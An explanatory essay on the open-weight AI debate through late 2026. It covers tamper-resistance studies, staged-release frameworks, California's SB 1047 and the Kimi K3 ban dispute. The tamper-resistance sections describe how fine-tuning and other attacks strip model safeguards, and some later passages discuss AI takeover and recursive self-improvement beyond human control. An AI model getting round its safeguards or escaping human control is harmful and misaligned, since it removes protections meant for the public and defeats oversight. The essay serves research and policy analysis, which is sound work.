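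Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard in public weights, so a practical defence can only make harmful changes more difficult. Elizabeth Seger and Rishi Bommasani, who led the opposing papers of 2023, co-wrote the 2026 paper.

People who treat tamper resistance as a crux therefore need to specify how difficult it must be to remove a model's safeguards. Researchers usually measure this difficulty in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a batch of examples. But steps are a poor measure of effort because, as Casper and colleagues note, thousands of them may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, though nobody knows by how much.

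A defence also has to stop the most skilled attackers, because one team can strip a model's safeguards and share the result with people who could not have done it themselves. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives this as a reason to set lower danger thresholds for open models. Thousands of open text models with disabled safeguards already circulate.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

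Training a model to refuse dangerous questions usually leaves the information needed to answer them in its weights, and an attacker only has to get the model to output it. If the model never learned that information, the attacker has to train the model on it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether keeping such information out of the training data makes a safeguard last longer.

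They built a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches each training document for terms from a list related to dangerous biology. About 92% of documents contain too few of them to need a closer look.
2. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and rejects those it judges too close to the dangerous topics.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had caught, including many harmless ones.

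They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of a dangerous topic.

The tests asked about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice questions by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also wrote a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately.

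On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing biology, the filtered models substantially resisted through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of related text, more than ten times what the earlier defences could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. A hospital that adapted a filtered model for its own notes would therefore be unlikely to weaken the safeguard by accident.

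### What filtering could not prevent

A model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so it complemented filtering. However, no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

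This failure may matter less than it seems, because anyone who can find the right text could read it without a model. But experts are better than novices at finding and using technical sources, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

The experiment also measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out an attack, and its models were far smaller than the leading open models of 2026. The result is good evidence that a safeguard can be durable for one field of knowledge in a small model. Ruth would need to see it repeated on a model like the one she was worried about.

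Filtering may also work less well for other subjects. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to produce more durable safeguards when developers remove data on a whole scientific field than when they target a narrow topic or a tendency such as toxic speech. They also report that filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, though developers publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison.

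Hacking is especially hard to safeguard against because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. For example, Moonshot filtered cyber-related data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but this only slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability. The best-tested safeguard doesn't cover cybersecurity, where the evidence of danger from open models is now most convincing.

Developers might instead separate dangerous abilities from useful ones inside the model. Thinking Machines is researching whether this is possible. Other researchers have trained models to keep selected abilities in modules that developers could leave out of a release, but Concordia AI and Z.ai note that this has worked only at small scale.

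### Training a model to resist changes

The main alternative to filtering is to train a model that already has the dangerous knowledge to keep refusing harmful requests even after someone alters it. Developers can do this, for example, by simulating attacks during training. Related "unlearning" methods try to erase the knowledge, but they often only hide it.

Researchers who propose such defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps or more. Casper and colleagues found that the best last only several hundred when other teams test them. A dialogue that treats tamper resistance as a crux should therefore rely on tests by people who did not design the defence.

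According to *Media Monitor*, MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that a recent preprint had found no current approach that withstands all tampering. *Media Monitor* does not name the preprint. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, February 2026) reported a very similar result, but only for defences that rely on refusals.

They tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried many attack settings for each combination, because a defence that withstands an attack with some settings can fail with others. They also required the altered model to keep at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test. Without that rule, they might have counted an attack as successful when the model agreed to every request but was too damaged to help.

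All 21 models failed. After the most effective attack, each scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully a model helps with harmful requests. Most of the models were small, but early tests on two larger ones gave similar results.

The best-performing extra defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But the protected model answered only about 18% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version, so few people would choose to use it. Some defences did much better against a deliberately weakened attack; one, once tuned, cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. No defence held up against the full-strength attack, but those that resisted the weaker one might stop a careless user or a half-hearted attacker.

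Hossain and colleagues did not test filtered training data, so their results don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies suggest that leaving knowledge out of the training data makes a model much harder to tamper with than teaching it to refuse does. As of late 2026, advocates of restriction can still fairly say that no published safeguard has survived every attack researchers have tried, but it is no longer true that every safeguard can be removed almost immediately.

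### What developers report doing

Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved problems in five areas and check whether developers mention working in those areas. They read the technical reports for ten widely used model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations.

| Area | What developers would do | Reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | Keep harmful material out | 6 of 10 |
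| **Tamper-resistant training** | Make safeguards harder to remove | 0 of 10 |
| **Tampering tests** | Try to remove the safeguards before release | 1 of 10 |
| **Staged deployment** | Widen access gradually | 0 of 10 |
| **Tracing** | Mark models so that people can identify altered copies | 0 of 10 |

Only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss described tampering tests. Six reports discussed training data, at lengths ranging from a few sentences to a full section in IBM's report on Granite. Some described safety work late in training, which may be less durable than filtering the data from the start.

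The survey covers only what developers had reported by October 2025, so it may miss work they did not report. Practice has also changed since then. Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five areas, but the company staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Casper and colleagues think private companies still have little incentive to develop strong safeguards, because the work is risky and any defence can withstand only a limited amount of tampering.

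### Staged release while the question is open

Until safeguards last, developers can limit who gets the weights. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues for this in *Beyond the Binary*, which is dated July 2025 and appeared as a preprint in February 2026. It wants access to a model to depend on how safe the developer can show it to be. It describes four broad levels of access:

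- **Open download** would remain appropriate for most models.
- **Verified download** would give the weights of some riskier models to credentialed researchers, who would have to keep them secure. UK Biobank handles sensitive health data in a similar way.
- **A sandbox** would let researchers experiment with a model on a controlled system without handling its weights.
- **No release** would apply to any model that nobody could release safely.

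The proposal does not specify what evidence each level requires. It recommends that government AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. It also recommends safety cases, in which a developer makes a precise claim about safety, presents evidence and explains why the evidence supports it. For instance, a developer might claim that restoring a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses would cost more than a stated sum, and support this with tampering tests by an outside group.

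The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is more specific. It sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | What the assessment finds | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously altered versions | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| **Yellow** | Risk is tolerable only with precautions by the developer and hosting sites | Stages the release or limits access |
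| **Red** | The model crosses a line for unacceptable danger | Suspends the release and reassesses the model |

Staged release still requires durable safeguards, because many of the yellow zone's precautions depend on the developer controlling access and stop working once anyone can download the weights. Before the last stage, the developer would therefore have to show that altered versions of the model were acceptably safe, or that society's defences had improved enough to cope with them.

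Early stages provide only some of that evidence. They show how people use a model and give defenders time to prepare, but users of an ordinary service cannot alter the model's weights. A service that lets customers fine-tune the model would reveal more. The staged release of GLM-5.3 may have helped defenders, but it did not produce lasting safeguards, since Anthropic later got past most of the model's refusals without fine-tuning.

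Developers could also use technical options that fall between a closed service and full release. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest stays on the developer's server. This slows the model down, and an attacker might reconstruct the missing part. Encrypted models that work only with the developer's cooperation are further from practical use, since current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters.

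The Centre for Future Generations concedes that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open access. Most of the world would then be left without those models, and staged release would amount to a permanent restriction on them.

### Who judges the evidence

Someone has to decide when a model may move to the next stage, and that gives them power over everyone waiting for it. In the blog post *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, Bedor (2026) accuses leading AI companies of wanting "responsible gatekeepers" so that the companies can charge for access. The post suggests that their "trusted users" would be their most profitable customers. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, describes open models as the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism.

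Bedor's accusation applies best to current practice, in which developers mostly judge their own models. The Centre for Future Generations would give public institutes a leading role in setting the standards. This would reduce the commercial conflict of interest, but it would not help a dissident whose government decides who counts as a credentialed researcher. The Centre's suggestion that safety institutes could work with national security agencies and use classified data in their evaluations would make the problem worse, because outsiders might be unable to check why an institute had held a model back.

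Restriction advocates can reply that publishing weights is also an exercise of power, because one company imposes the risk on everyone and nobody can reverse its decision. Casper and colleagues write that some models might enable serious misuse if developers publish the weights, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if developers keep them closed.

The judges would have less room to favour their allies if they published in advance which test results they required, let an outside group repeat the tests and had to decide by a fixed date. The two sides would still disagree about what to do if the evidence was inconclusive by then. AI Frontiers would allow the release unless regulators could show an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures would not reduce. The Centre for Future Generations would keep the weights closed until the developer had credible evidence that the risks were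 under control.

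## When dialogue gave way to public campaigns

Experts at a meeting can agree that a few future models might be too dangerous to publish without deciding which ones. Lawmakers and officials who want to restrict models have to decide, which gives people who would lose from the decision a reason to campaign instead of examining what their disagreement depends on. Such campaigns took place in 2024 over a California bill, and again in July 2026 after reports that US officials were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models.

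### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to make developers of the largest AI models take precautions against disasters. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, co-sponsored it. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan and test whether the model could help cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack costing at least $500 million. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

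Openness advocates objected most to the rules on shutdown and modified models. Developers had to be able to shut a model down completely, and critics read the early text as covering copies on other people's computers, which nobody can switch off remotely. Developers also had to guard against harm from modified versions. If someone removed a model's safeguards and used it in an attack, the state could sue the company that had published the weights, arguing that it had taken too little care.

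Wiener amended both duties. By early summer, the shutdown duty covered only models and copies the developer controlled, so it did not apply to downloaded weights. An August amendment made anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model responsible for the result. Other August amendments, several of which Anthropic had requested, dropped a planned state agency and changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care." They also largely limited fines to cases where harm had happened or was imminent.

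Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Meta, Google and OpenAI still opposed it, and Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent Wiener a joint letter of concern.

Some of the continuing opposition was based on an earlier version of the bill, which required developers to shut down copies they did not control. In August, after that requirement had been removed, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community because programmers would fear losing the software they built on.

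The objection about modified models was stronger. The $10 million threshold shifted responsibility away from the original developer only for expensive changes, but the MIT researchers had stripped Llama 2's safeguards for about $200. The developer would still have had to take reasonable care over versions like that. Wiener's supporters could reply that a law should address such cheap tampering, and that the bill applied a simple marginal risk test by excluding harm from information people could easily find elsewhere. But no known safeguard survived fine-tuning in 2024, so nobody could tell an open developer what reasonable care required. A cautious company might have stopped publishing its largest models.

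The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main objection, which did not concern open weights, was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, while smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

Structured discussion resumed in California soon after the campaign ended, when Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on rules for frontier models. The group's leaders included Li and the president of the Carnegie Endowment, which had organised the Bellagio meeting that April. Rishi Bommasani, who had co-led the work on marginal risk, was a lead writer of the group's 2025 report.

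### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights on 27 July. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). However, Chris McGuire told the think tank CFR that a joint US and UK government assessment put it about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities.

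Four days after the launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered several measures the year before:

- **Trade blacklist:** The Commerce Department could have added Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, effectively cutting off American access without a licence.
- **Security warning:** The National Security Agency and a White House office could have discouraged US companies from using the models.
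- **Liability for hosts:** An executive order could have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- **Supply-chain rules:** The Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open models, using its powers to protect domestic supply chains.

Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked all of these, but some of those colleagues had since left. Axios' sources also said the government could use purchasing rules and public pressure to push companies away from Chinese models without a formal ban.

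According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios then accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, which means training a model on its outputs. He also said Moonshot had obtained advanced chips, partly through computing clusters in Thailand. Moonshot denied distilling other models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes Nathan Lambert, who argued that the timing made it unlikely that Fable 5 had any effect.

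On 24 July, 25 companies published an open letter in defence of open weights. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

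Dario Amodei published Anthropic's reply on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He wrote that people had accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business, and he denied that it had ever advocated one.

### Comparing the letter and the reply

| Subject | The letter | Amodei's reply | How far apart they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bans** | The government should not prohibit open weights or restrict them prematurely | Stopping US businesses from using open models would not stop attackers | Close |
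| **Mandatory testing** | No position, but it supports evaluation and protections tied to demonstrated harm | All sufficiently capable models should have to undergo testing before release | Far apart on whether rules should wait for harm |
| **Attack and defence** | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Attackers may well gain more, especially in biology | Apart, but less than the reply suggests |
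| **Distillation** | It is a normal technique, and targeted measures can deal with unlawful uses | The government should crack down on industrial-scale operations | Close on the remedy, apart on the danger |
| **Concentrated power** | A few companies could control a critical technology | Authoritarian governments could gain the strongest models | They discuss different dangers |

The agreement on bans leaves a lot undecided. Amodei opposes banning open-weight models "as a category", but that position would still allow blocking a particular model that fails a test. The companies oppose only "premature" restrictions, which leaves room for later ones. Neither text specifies what evidence would justify withholding a model.

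Amodei argues against a stronger claim about defence than the companies made. He disagrees that openness "necessarily" makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. The companies wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that defenders need comparable models, but they did not say that defenders would gain more overall. He was also thinking mainly of biology, while the companies were thinking mainly of cyberattacks.

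As Amodei points out, both texts recommend targeted legal and commercial measures against improper distillation. But the companies treat distillation mainly as a question of fair business, whereas he thinks it helps an authoritarian state get within a few months of the American frontier. That difference affects what the government should do. Just Security's article on regulating Chinese models argues that companies should take complaints about stolen intellectual property to the US International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports, instead of relying on national security powers. A trade case could compensate for a commercial wrong, but it might take too long for someone who thinks the balance of military power is at stake.

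The two texts hardly engage with each other on concentrated power. Amodei accepts that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses, but does not answer the worry that a few private companies will control advanced AI. The companies do not address his fear that a government could train a powerful model in secret and give it only to its army. Publishing weights could weaken a private monopoly without stopping a government from doing this, while restricting chip exports could slow that government but leave the monopoly in place.

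Much of the common ground from Bellagio in 2024 survived. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and the companies accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Both also favour evaluating models over assuming closed ones are safer. But the Bellagio signatories had agreed that some future models could justify restrictions before anyone proved that those models caused harm. Amodei still takes that position. Employees of Meta, Google and Hugging Face signed at Bellagio, but it is unclear whether the companies agree, because their letter calls for protections against "real and demonstrated harms".

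### Does mandatory testing amount to a ban?

Many openness advocates did not believe Amodei's denial. Iaso (2026) argued in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that mandatory safety testing is "functionally a ban". Iaso runs a small open model at home to summarise chat messages, and feared that government reviewers would keep progress inside the largest companies. Iaso also complained that Amodei never explained what the testing would involve.

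Iaso's example does not support the charge, because Amodei favoured proposals that exempt less capable models entirely. A 35-billion-parameter model summarising messages on a home computer would probably be exempt. The complaint about vagueness is fairer, because whether testing amounts to a ban depends on the criteria for passing, and the reply does not include those criteria.

| What the law could require | Likely effect on the most capable open models |
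|---|---|
| Test the model and publish the results | Developers could still release it |
| Block the model if an altered version would add serious risk | Some models would pass and others would not |
| Block the model unless its safeguards survive every known attack | No current model would pass, so this would amount to a ban |
| Test each model with the safeguards its developer can maintain | Closed models could pass while equally skilled open ones failed |

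The last requirement is the hardest to judge. It would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also let companies sell closed models with abilities that nobody could release openly. Openness advocates could fairly describe that as a ban on open models above a certain level of ability, even though closed models would face the same test.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 blog post, found Amodei's support for models without dangerous capabilities ambiguous because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. GLM-5.3 had them within weeks. A testing law that failed every model with such abilities would block frontier open models as models improved. If the law instead judged a release by how much damage it would add, the result would depend on defences and on the models already available.

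The two Just Security articles both call for testing Chinese AI models, but they propose very different policies. *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* would let any model onto the US market after it passed tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It argues that the preliminary government assessment of K3 shows such reviews are feasible, and notes that China already screens AI models before companies offer them to the public. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would also test models for political alignment with a foreign adversary and for weaknesses that let attackers hijack them. It predicts that "no Chinese model would come close" to passing, and proposes using the results to support legal restrictions. It opposes a hasty ban, but its approach might have much the same effect on Moonshot as a ban.

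Neither policy could recall weights that people had already downloaded. Requiring testing for market access would mainly affect cloud companies and other businesses that offer the model to customers. This could still matter for K3, which is so large, at 2.8 trillion parameters, that most people would use it through such a business.

The charge that testing is a ban also depends on whether developers know the rules in advance. Over the summer, a dispute about a security vulnerability led the US government to impose export controls that took Anthropic's own Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration what public process and standards it used to decide that a model was risky enough to restrict. The charge would be much weaker if the government published its pass mark, set a deadline for its decision and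 let developers appeal. Without those protections, officials could block a release by not finishing the test.

### Safety advocates who see more urgent problems

Many safety advocates did not oppose open weights, although the campaign made them look united against them. Astral Codex Ten reported that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral, and knew of none that made open weights central to its activism. Some had proposed policies that might rule out open models, but presented this as a side effect.

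danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, went further. The most urgent danger, on this view, is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors until people can no longer control them. Open models are not yet good enough to do this, and most people who download one lack the enormous computing power that AI research requires. The leading companies have both the computing power and stronger private models, so the post calls for stopping development at the frontier. The writer discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, which is a reason for caution, but the argument about computing power does not depend on the writer's employer.

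An Astral Codex Ten post also argues that open models are unlikely to cause an AI takeover while closed ones stay about six months ahead. If the closed models were well aligned, they could warn people and help them prepare. The post describes criminal misuse as a more serious concern but argues against fighting for restrictions now, because early attacks would probably be small enough for governments to react before a catastrophe. For example, a model that doubled the deadliness of an anthrax attack would probably come before one that multiplied it by a thousand. Campaigning for a ban beforehand would use up political support that safety advocates need to prevent a takeover, which might come without warning.

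This argument about priorities is sensible, but relying on a small early disaster is risky. As the post acknowledges, biological attacks are so rare that nobody may attempt one in the short time between a slightly helpful model and an extremely helpful one. A government that acted after the first attack also could not recall the model used in it. Mcmurchie (2026) similarly argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that knowledge that helps someone build a biological weapon could be just as deadly in ten years, however much safer newer models become.

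These views also explain how someone could support open weights and still worry deeply about AI. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI had signed the letter on open weights days earlier. The two requests are compatible, because slowing the most advanced development does not require anyone to stop publishing weaker models.

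### What caused the breakdowns

Commercial interest played a part in both disputes. SB 1047 would have imposed costs on the companies that opposed it. Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider use of open models could increase chip sales for Nvidia, which helped lead the 2026 campaign. Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides had kept the discussion shallow.

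But commercial interest predicts the companies' positions poorly. Google and OpenAI sell access to closed models, as Anthropic does, yet they signed the letter. Anthropic supported SB 1047 after the amendments, although the bill would have regulated its own models. Companies may have signed for the publicity or because they thought a ban would hurt them in other ways, but commercial interest doesn't explain much if it can account for any decision they make.

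Deadlines mattered more in California, where the legislature had to pass the bill by the end of August and the main amendments came about two weeks before that. People who had spent months opposing an earlier version had little time to study the new one, let alone test whether their cruxes had changed. But the deadline also led Wiener to change the text in response to specific objections, while the Bellagio participants, who had no legislative deadline, left the hardest questions open.

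The pressure in July 2026 came from Moonshot's planned release on the 27th and from reports that officials might act at any time. No bill was waiting for a vote, but a company that feared a sudden ban had good reason to sign a short letter immediately rather than join a long discussion about thresholds.

Distrust best explains why concessions and apparent agreement did so little to calm either dispute. Opponents of SB 1047 kept attacking the shutdown duty after Wiener had narrowed it. In 2026, Amodei rejected a ban, and Iaso responded by inferring an unstated meaning from the testing proposal. One of Axios' anonymous sources claimed that leading AI labs or their allies had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. If that was true of Anthropic, Amodei's denial was misleading. But Axios did not name the labs, so readers could not check,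 and each side could believe the version that fitted its existing view.

OpenAI's behaviour probably made matters worse. Two days before the letter came out, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI then signed the letter within days. Its position may have been consistent, since a spokesperson had said that advances in Chinese models were "not an argument against openness". But someone who heard only the warnings would have had a very different impression of what the company wanted from someone who read only the letter.

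The absence of Chinese developers from earlier talks made the American quarrel of 2026 harder to resolve, though it probably did not start the quarrel and had nothing to do with SB 1047. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. No Bellagio author came from a Chinese developer, and the July letter did not mention China. American companies could therefore have settled all their disagreements with each other without affecting what the Chinese developer Moonshot published.

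There was more to discuss with the Chinese side than the campaign implied. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) suggests that China's government is undecided about how to balance openness and control. Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech but also called for measures against loss of control. Publishing weights helps Chinese start-ups attract investment and talent, and lets other people supply the computing power that chip restrictions make scarce. Webster thinks cyber threats to China's own interests could eventually persuade officials to restrict releases. Those threats would have given Chinese and American participants a concrete risk to assess together.

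Chinese state media instead treated the reported US limits as part of a contest for technological dominance. In the Global Times article *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, Zhang (2026) quoted Chinese experts who said restrictions would expose American weaknesses without stopping China's progress. In that setting, a Chinese company that accepted an American safety test could seem to be giving in to a rival.

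### Talks by December 2026

Discussion resumed after July, but mostly in separate groups. On the day of Amodei's reply, technology companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote safety and security (SiliconANGLE, *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not part of it (Cawley, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026). Those three were soon planning their own standards body, and OpenAI confirmed the work in September. The body would be modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

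The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body could eventually supply the testing standards missing from Amodei's reply. But if three companies that mainly sell closed models wrote those standards without open developers, they would confirm the suspicion of regulatory capture.

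The exchange of public letters also continued. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Gold replied the same day in *An open letter to Dario* (2026), demanding that companies publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold also wanted a slower race and believed Amodei was sincere, but chose almost the opposite means. Their disagreement would have suited a double crux exercise on whether publishing weights slows development.

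Governments did little to fill the gap. Hedlin found that what the US should do about open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention by the time Xi visited Washington on 24 September. Mcmurchie mentions that talks between the Trump administration and technology executives ended in a voluntary safety accord, and calls the accord underwhelming.

Smaller exchanges were more like the earlier dialogues. CNAS held its public discussion with Hugging Face and EleutherAI in September, and Lambert answered critics in October by comparing an earlier prediction with what had happened. In November, Concordia AI and Z.ai published their framework, which gave a Chinese developer's view of when to withhold a model. By early December, the letter's signatories and Anthropic had not published a joint text on open weights, and developers like Moonshot still had no forum to negotiate one with them.
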